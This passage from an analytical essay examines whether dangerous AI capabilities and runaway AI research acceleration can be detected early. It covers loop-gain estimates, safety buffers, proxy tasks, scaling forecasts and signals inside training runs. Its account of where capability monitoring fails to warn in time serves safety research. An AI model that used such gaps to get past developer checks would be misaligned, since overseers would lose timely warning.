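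Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real loop gain, which they treat as the product of three quantities:

- **How much software improves when research effort grows.** Both software efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **How much capability improves with software.** They estimate that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
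- **How much research effort grows with capability.** They have almost no direct evidence for this.

They therefore ask how large the third quantity would have to be for the product to exceed 1, and find that each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have had to become at least 15% more productive after the change.

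The only available figure is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. The loop gain would then be about 0.56, which is below 1. In either of the models above, feedback of that strength would eventually make software progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

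This estimate could change a lot in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, citing a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. If the true gain were twofold, the loop gain would be 0.28. But they also think the effect per point has been increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the effect would be 19% per point, above their threshold.

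The first quantity is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual gain in software efficiency, but the estimates they list range from 1.5-fold for initial training at small scale to tenfold for the whole development process. The table repeats their calculation for four of the possible values, keeping their assumption that research inputs triple each year and using the fourfold productivity figure.

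| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Productivity gain per index point needed for self-sustaining acceleration | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3× | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5× | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10× | 7% | 1.18 |

The table shows that the tipping point lies well inside the range of uncertainty, but the last row isn't evidence that AI research has already passed it. Research inputs may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the loop gain. For instance, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

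The evidence that the loop is getting stronger is better than the evidence about how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Neither number can be converted directly into research progress, since more code is not the same as more discoveries.

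The main argument against a runaway is that something other than software will hold research back. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for results. AI may also run out of easy improvements. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same. If AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient, the total cost falls by 45%. If it makes that step 100 times as efficient, the total falls by 49.5%, and no further improvement to that step can bring the reduction above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*, in which progress accelerates on its own for a time and then stalls. An observer could mistake a spurt for a permanent change, and so for a tipping point.

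Forecasters have also been cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI's effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. Those forecasts predate most of the evidence above. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. However, a system could do that without setting off an acceleration.

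Even if the carry-over model is right, the loop has been changing too fast for a good warning. Reported productivity gains went from roughly nothing to fourfold in little more than a year. With a loop gain of 0.56 and six months per period, a disturbance takes about 10 months to lose 63% of its size. If discoveries get harder as in the example above, it takes more than three years. Time-scale separation requires disturbances to fade much faster than the control parameter changes, and neither of these times is short enough.

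### Feedback in society

The feedback may also run through people instead of research. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term *accumulative risk* for the possibility that many smaller harms from AI, rather than a single decisive event such as an AI takeover, gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Like the lake, the system in her account loses resilience and then meets a disturbance that it would once have survived. If she is right, the warning sign would be that societies take longer to recover from successive shocks, such as large cyberattacks or waves of fraud. But her hypothesis doesn't identify a state variable that researchers could track.

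The model of human skill by Park and colleagues has the dynamics that early-warning theory requires. In it, people hand over more of their work to AI when it does that work better than they do. Near the state in which people keep their skills, a temporary rise in reliance on AI fades at a rate proportional to 1 − K, where K is AI capability relative to a human expert. That rate falls by 70% as K goes from 0.5 to 0.85 and reaches zero at K = 1, where the skilled state loses its stability. This is ordinary critical slowing down, and researchers could look for it by measuring how long reliance on AI takes to fall back after a temporary increase, such as during a free trial.

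In the simulations, however, skill falls most steeply at about K = 0.85, long before the slowing is complete. Park and colleagues explain that chance events push individual people into dependence while the skilled state is still stable. They locate the threshold at the steepest point of a curve rather than deriving it from the equations. By their measure, based on exams and coding tests, the original GPT-4 was already at 0.86 in March 2023. Either human skill has been collapsing since then, or such tests are a poor measure of how much people can hand over to AI.

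### Whether the tipping point coincides with a developer's threshold

A model could cross the thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks whatever the loop gain. Only Anthropic's AI research threshold, which a model can meet by replacing the company's researchers or by doubling the pace of progress, could plausibly lie at the tipping point.

Self-sustaining acceleration need not begin when AI replaces all human researchers. Good assumed that an explosion must follow once machines can do the research, but Cunningham and colleagues show that it need not if discoveries get harder quickly enough. The example with β = 1.2 assumes that AI does all the research, and its pace holds steady at 0.5. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin before AI replaced everyone, if AI helped the remaining staff enough.

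The doubling condition comes closer. In Anthropic's example, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still tripled as usual, software would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three times its normal pace. That is a loop gain of two-thirds in both models, so the threshold would come before the tipping point, as a cautious threshold should. But the factor of two isn't an estimate of the critical value, so the margin is partly luck. If the normal pace already includes some help from AI, the loop gain at the threshold would be higher and the margin smaller.

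Anthropic also requires the acceleration to look likely to continue, which is hard to judge early on. In the example in which discoveries get harder, the pace is steady at 0.5. If β suddenly drops to 0.7, the pace climbs towards a new steady value of 3. If β drops to 0.5 instead, the loop gain is 1.2 and the pace climbs without limit. After six months, the pace is 0.57 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, and after a year it is 0.64 and 0.72. Published estimates of how fast software improves differ by far more than that, so a developer could be well past the tipping point before it could tell from its own measurements whether the speed-up was a runaway or large but limited.

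## Warning by margin, proxy and forecast

If models lose no stability as they approach a capability threshold, developers have to get warning by estimating how far away the threshold is. They can measure this distance on the dangerous task itself, infer it from easier tasks, or forecast it from smaller or earlier models. These methods don't require a stable state, but each depends on an assumption about how ability grows.

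### How large a buffer has to be

A *safety buffer* is the gap between a capability threshold and a lower *alert level* at which the developer starts to act. It has to be wide enough that, if a model tests just below the alert level, no successor will cross the threshold before the developer has tested again and prepared its safeguards.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 50% time horizon of 80 hours on hacking tasks. Real thresholds aren't stated in hours, but a number lets us work through an example. Suppose also that horizons double every four months, which is close to the recent rate for software tasks, and that the developer tests every three months and needs another three to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert level, so three months pass before the next test and three more before the safeguards are ready. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in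 those six months, so the alert level has to be 28 hours.

If T is the testing interval, L the time needed to prepare and D the doubling time, then

buffer = 2^((T + L)/D)

The table gives the buffer for three months of preparation.

| Testing interval | Doubling every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| 3 months | 2.8× | 4.0× | 8.0× |
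| 6 months | 4.8× | 8.0× | 22.6× |

Misjudging the growth rate causes a larger error in the required buffer when a developer tests rarely. If the doubling time turns out to be two months instead of four, the required buffer doubles with monthly tests and grows almost fivefold with tests every six months.

The buffer also has to allow for error in the test. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate, and an error of that size could hide most of a 2.8-fold gain. Multiplying the two factors gives a buffer of 6.4 and an alert level of about 12 hours. If the measurement was right and the trend held, this alert would come almost 11 months before the threshold, although the safeguards take only three months to prepare. A developer racing its competitors may find such an early alert hard to accept.

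The alert level must also lie within the range that the test can measure. METR's current tasks can measure only up to 16 hours, so with a 6.4-fold buffer they could provide proper warning only for thresholds up to about 100 hours.

The formula treats growth as continuous, but models arrive one at a time. A developer that moves straight to a model with far more compute could cross the whole buffer in one step, however often it tests its finished models. It can shorten the step by training intermediate sizes first or by testing unfinished versions during training. Evaluation time limits how much it can shorten the step, since METR typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model.

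### Easier tasks and single steps

A developer can also set the alert on an easier task that models should pass first. Suppose a dangerous task has ten equally hard, independent steps. If the easier task consists of five of those steps, a model with a 50% chance of passing it has a 25% chance of completing all ten. If it consists of only two, that model has about a 3% chance of completing all ten, so the two-step task gives earlier warning.

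This works only if models acquire abilities in the expected order, and METR's results suggest that they do so only roughly. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that averages 50% on tasks of a certain length may therefore succeed every time on some of them, possibly including a dangerous one.

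Another error makes alerts come too early. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and AI agents did worse on messier tasks. A developer that relies on tasks like METR's will probably overestimate what a model can do in the real world, which is safer than underestimating it.

When the whole task is too hard for any current model, a developer can measure the success rate at each step and multiply the rates. In the 50-step example, a rise from 80% to 90% per step is easy to detect, even though the whole-task score stays close to zero.

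However, small errors in the estimated success rate per step can greatly change the forecast. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes a 50-step task 7.7% of the time, compared with 4.5% at a 94% success rate and 13% at 96%. Estimating the rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 500 attempts. The developer must also have identified every necessary step, and multiplying the rates assumes that the model can't correct its mistakes. If the model catches and repairs half of its errors, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of finishing rises from 7.7% to 28%.

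### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Small models are cheap to train, so a developer can study them before it commits to a large one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted curves to about 100 public models. Several abilities that had seemed emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves and could be predicted from small models. The paper also used scores on simpler tests to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. This supports using easier tasks as an alert.

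*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to predict when an ability will appear, using models too small to show it. The researchers train small models further on varying amounts of task data, which shifts the point at which the ability appears. They fit a curve to this shift and extend it back to almost no task data to predict how good a model must be to do the task after seeing just a few examples. The method assumes that the extra training brings out the ability a larger model would have, and doesn't teach the small model a shortcut.

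Such predictions can be unreliable when the gap in compute is too large. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to the success rates of models trained with less compute on school mathematics problems, then used it to predict the success rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful only if the largest model in the fit had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute.

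Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how often a model succeeded at least once in many attempts. This matters for misuse because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. To forecast success within 10,000 attempts, they had to include in the fit a model with at least about a thirtieth of the target model's compute.

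A hundredfold gap is large even at the frontier, where compute takes more than three years to grow that much. But the Pythia models shared their data and design, and many of the points in the fit were versions saved partway through the same training runs. A frontier developer changes its methods often, so its old models would be a poor guide and it would need a new series of small models each time.

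Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are unusually sensitive to their training settings. They fitted a curve for loss across models with 4 to 34 million parameters. They saw no regular curve when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. A developer that tuned its small models badly would underestimate their ability and might mistake the difference for a jump at larger scale.

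Predicting abilities is harder than predicting loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They also rely on a 2025 result that models with the same perplexity have the same abilities if their training data are the same. OpenAI's proposal to track progress partly by perplexity would therefore work best if developers kept the same training data, but they change it.

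### Forecasting the odds

When some training runs acquire an ability and others don't, a developer can forecast the chance that a run will acquire it. Zhao and colleagues argue that anyone extrapolating such an ability must predict both that chance and how well the successful runs perform.

Suppose that 2%, 5%, 12% and 27% of training runs produce an ability at four model sizes, each twice the last. The ratio of successes to failures rises about 2.6-fold with each doubling, so if that trend continued, about half the runs would succeed at the next size. A developer who trained one model at each of the four sizes would have a 60% chance of seeing only failures, and those results would give no reason to expect the ability soon.

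Getting this notice takes many runs. Even with 20 runs at the second size, there is a 36% chance that none succeeds. The forecast also assumes that the share of successes grows gradually from the start. In the addition experiment, successful runs appeared suddenly at a minimum size, and no trend among smaller models could have predicted that.

### How the warnings have done

Human forecasts of AI progress have recently been too low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This error is dangerous because a buffer sized for slow growth is too narrow for fast growth.

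OpenAI's High and Critical cyber levels are a practical test of an alert level, because a model should reach High first. OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High on 5 February 2026, about seven months before it announced that Astra had reached Critical. That gap is slightly longer than the six months the developer in the worked example needs for testing and preparation.

OpenAI was still adding monitoring for Astra in August, so either seven months was too short or the company had not used all of it. The High designation was a precaution, so the model may not have been at that level in February, and the actual gap may have been shorter.

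A developer that relies on a fixed test can also lose its measure of the remaining distance to a threshold just as that distance becomes small. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, OpenAI could no longer use that test to measure how much further the model's ability went.

### Signals inside a training run

A single training run comes much closer to meeting the conditions of early-warning theory, because the model's state carries over from one update to the next and the random choice of training examples keeps disturbing it. Several researchers have looked for precursors in training runs.

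Hennick and Corlouer proposed a warning signal in 2026. A researcher chooses a fixed set of examples and records the model's loss on each as training proceeds. These losses often fluctuate fairly independently. When the model begins to learn a skill that many of the examples require, their losses should start to move together, possibly before the average loss improves. The researcher can measure this from the covariances between the examples' losses over a sliding window of updates. The proposal covers four kinds of transition during training.

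Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that Hennick and Corlouer report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how useful their signal would be. Howe's own related probe at first seemed to give 34,200 updates of notice, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms and turned out to be detecting mainly the changes Howe had made to the training. This is a good reason to want a lead time and false-alarm rate for Hennick and Corlouer's method, though it doesn't refute the method.

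Howe's more successful forecasts use a known precursor. Language models learn *induction*, which means finding an earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence and copying what came next. They first need a *previous-token head*, a unit that attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and different seeds, and the appearance of this head predicted when each would learn induction. The median notice was 975 updates, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 updates of notice.

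Howe then trained ten models that could not learn induction, using data that made the previous-token head useful for another reason. The head formed in all ten, and every one produced a false alarm. The false alarms disappeared when the warning also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. Howe says the method has not been established for frontier models, partly because most worrying abilities have no known precursor.

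Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, suggests why the precursor comes first. In this account, an ability forms like a crystal in a supercooled liquid. Several parts of the network have to line up in the same attempt, with no benefit if even one is missing, and the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of missing parts. The ratio between the arrival times of the ability and its precursor should then be roughly constant.

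Dong estimated this ratio for induction as 1.24 from five Pythia models and used it to predict when six others would learn induction, with a median error of 5%. The ratio was almost the same for OLMo-1B, a model from a different developer. In Howe's experiments it was about 1.19, which is close to Dong's estimate.

The six predictions are weaker evidence than they seem because five of the models were versions of Pythia trained on the same data with duplicates removed. Howe found that induction appeared at the same point, after about 2.1 billion tokens, in all five Pythia models examined. Repeating the date from the first group might therefore have worked nearly as well as a forecast. OLMo-1B is a better test, but it is only one model. Dong's models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the work does not yet predict scores on standard benchmarks.

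Dong also derives a true fold. Let φ be how complete the ability is, from 0 to 1, and c the share of training data that exercises it. Then

dφ/dt = c·G(φ) − r·φ

where G(φ) is the pull towards the ability and r, the pull of the other data, is proportional to 1 − c. G is extremely small when φ is small, because a partly built ability earns nothing. Below a critical c, the only stable state is φ = 0. Above it, a second stable state appears, in which the model has the ability. In experiments on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, none of 12 runs acquired induction when c was 26% or less, and four of five did at 28%.

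This looks like the tipping point that early-warning theory needs, but the equation implies that a model about to gain the ability would show almost no sign of it. The recovery rate near φ = 0 is r, which falls by only 10% as c rises from 20% to 28%. The state without the ability remains stable beyond the fold, and the model leaves it by chance, as in a jump caused by noise.

Slowing down should occur in the other direction, as c falls, because the state with the ability then vanishes. In another of Dong's experiments, small networks that had acquired an ability kept it in all eight runs when c fell to 2%, and lost it in all eight when c fell to zero. Slower recovery might therefore be a warning that a model is about to lose an ability, but safety teams rarely worry about that.

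These precursors don't carry over from one model to the next. The previous-token head is part of one network's parameters, and a separately trained successor starts without it. The ratio of 1.24 may carry over, but a researcher can apply it only once the precursor has appeared in the new model, when the developer has already paid for much of the training. If an ability were due on day 60 of a run, Howe's results would put the alarm at about day 51. Nine days is enough to pause the run and test more carefully, but much less than the three months of preparation in the worked example.

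### Abilities that nobody tested

A buffer requires someone to have identified an ability and built a test for it. METR's tasks mostly involve software. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a model reaches the 12-hour alert level on hacking, and its horizon on some untested kind of dangerous work is ten times as long, or 120 hours. It would already be well past an 80-hour threshold for that work, so the buffer on hacking would not help. Hennick and Corlouer's method is a little less restricted, because researchers don't have to name the skill in advance, but it can detect only skills that their chosen examples require.

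An ecologist who sees a lake recovering more slowly can suspect trouble without knowing which species will take over. A developer who tests a model only for hacking and weapons abilities gets no comparable hint about other abilities, and may first learn of them from how people use the model.
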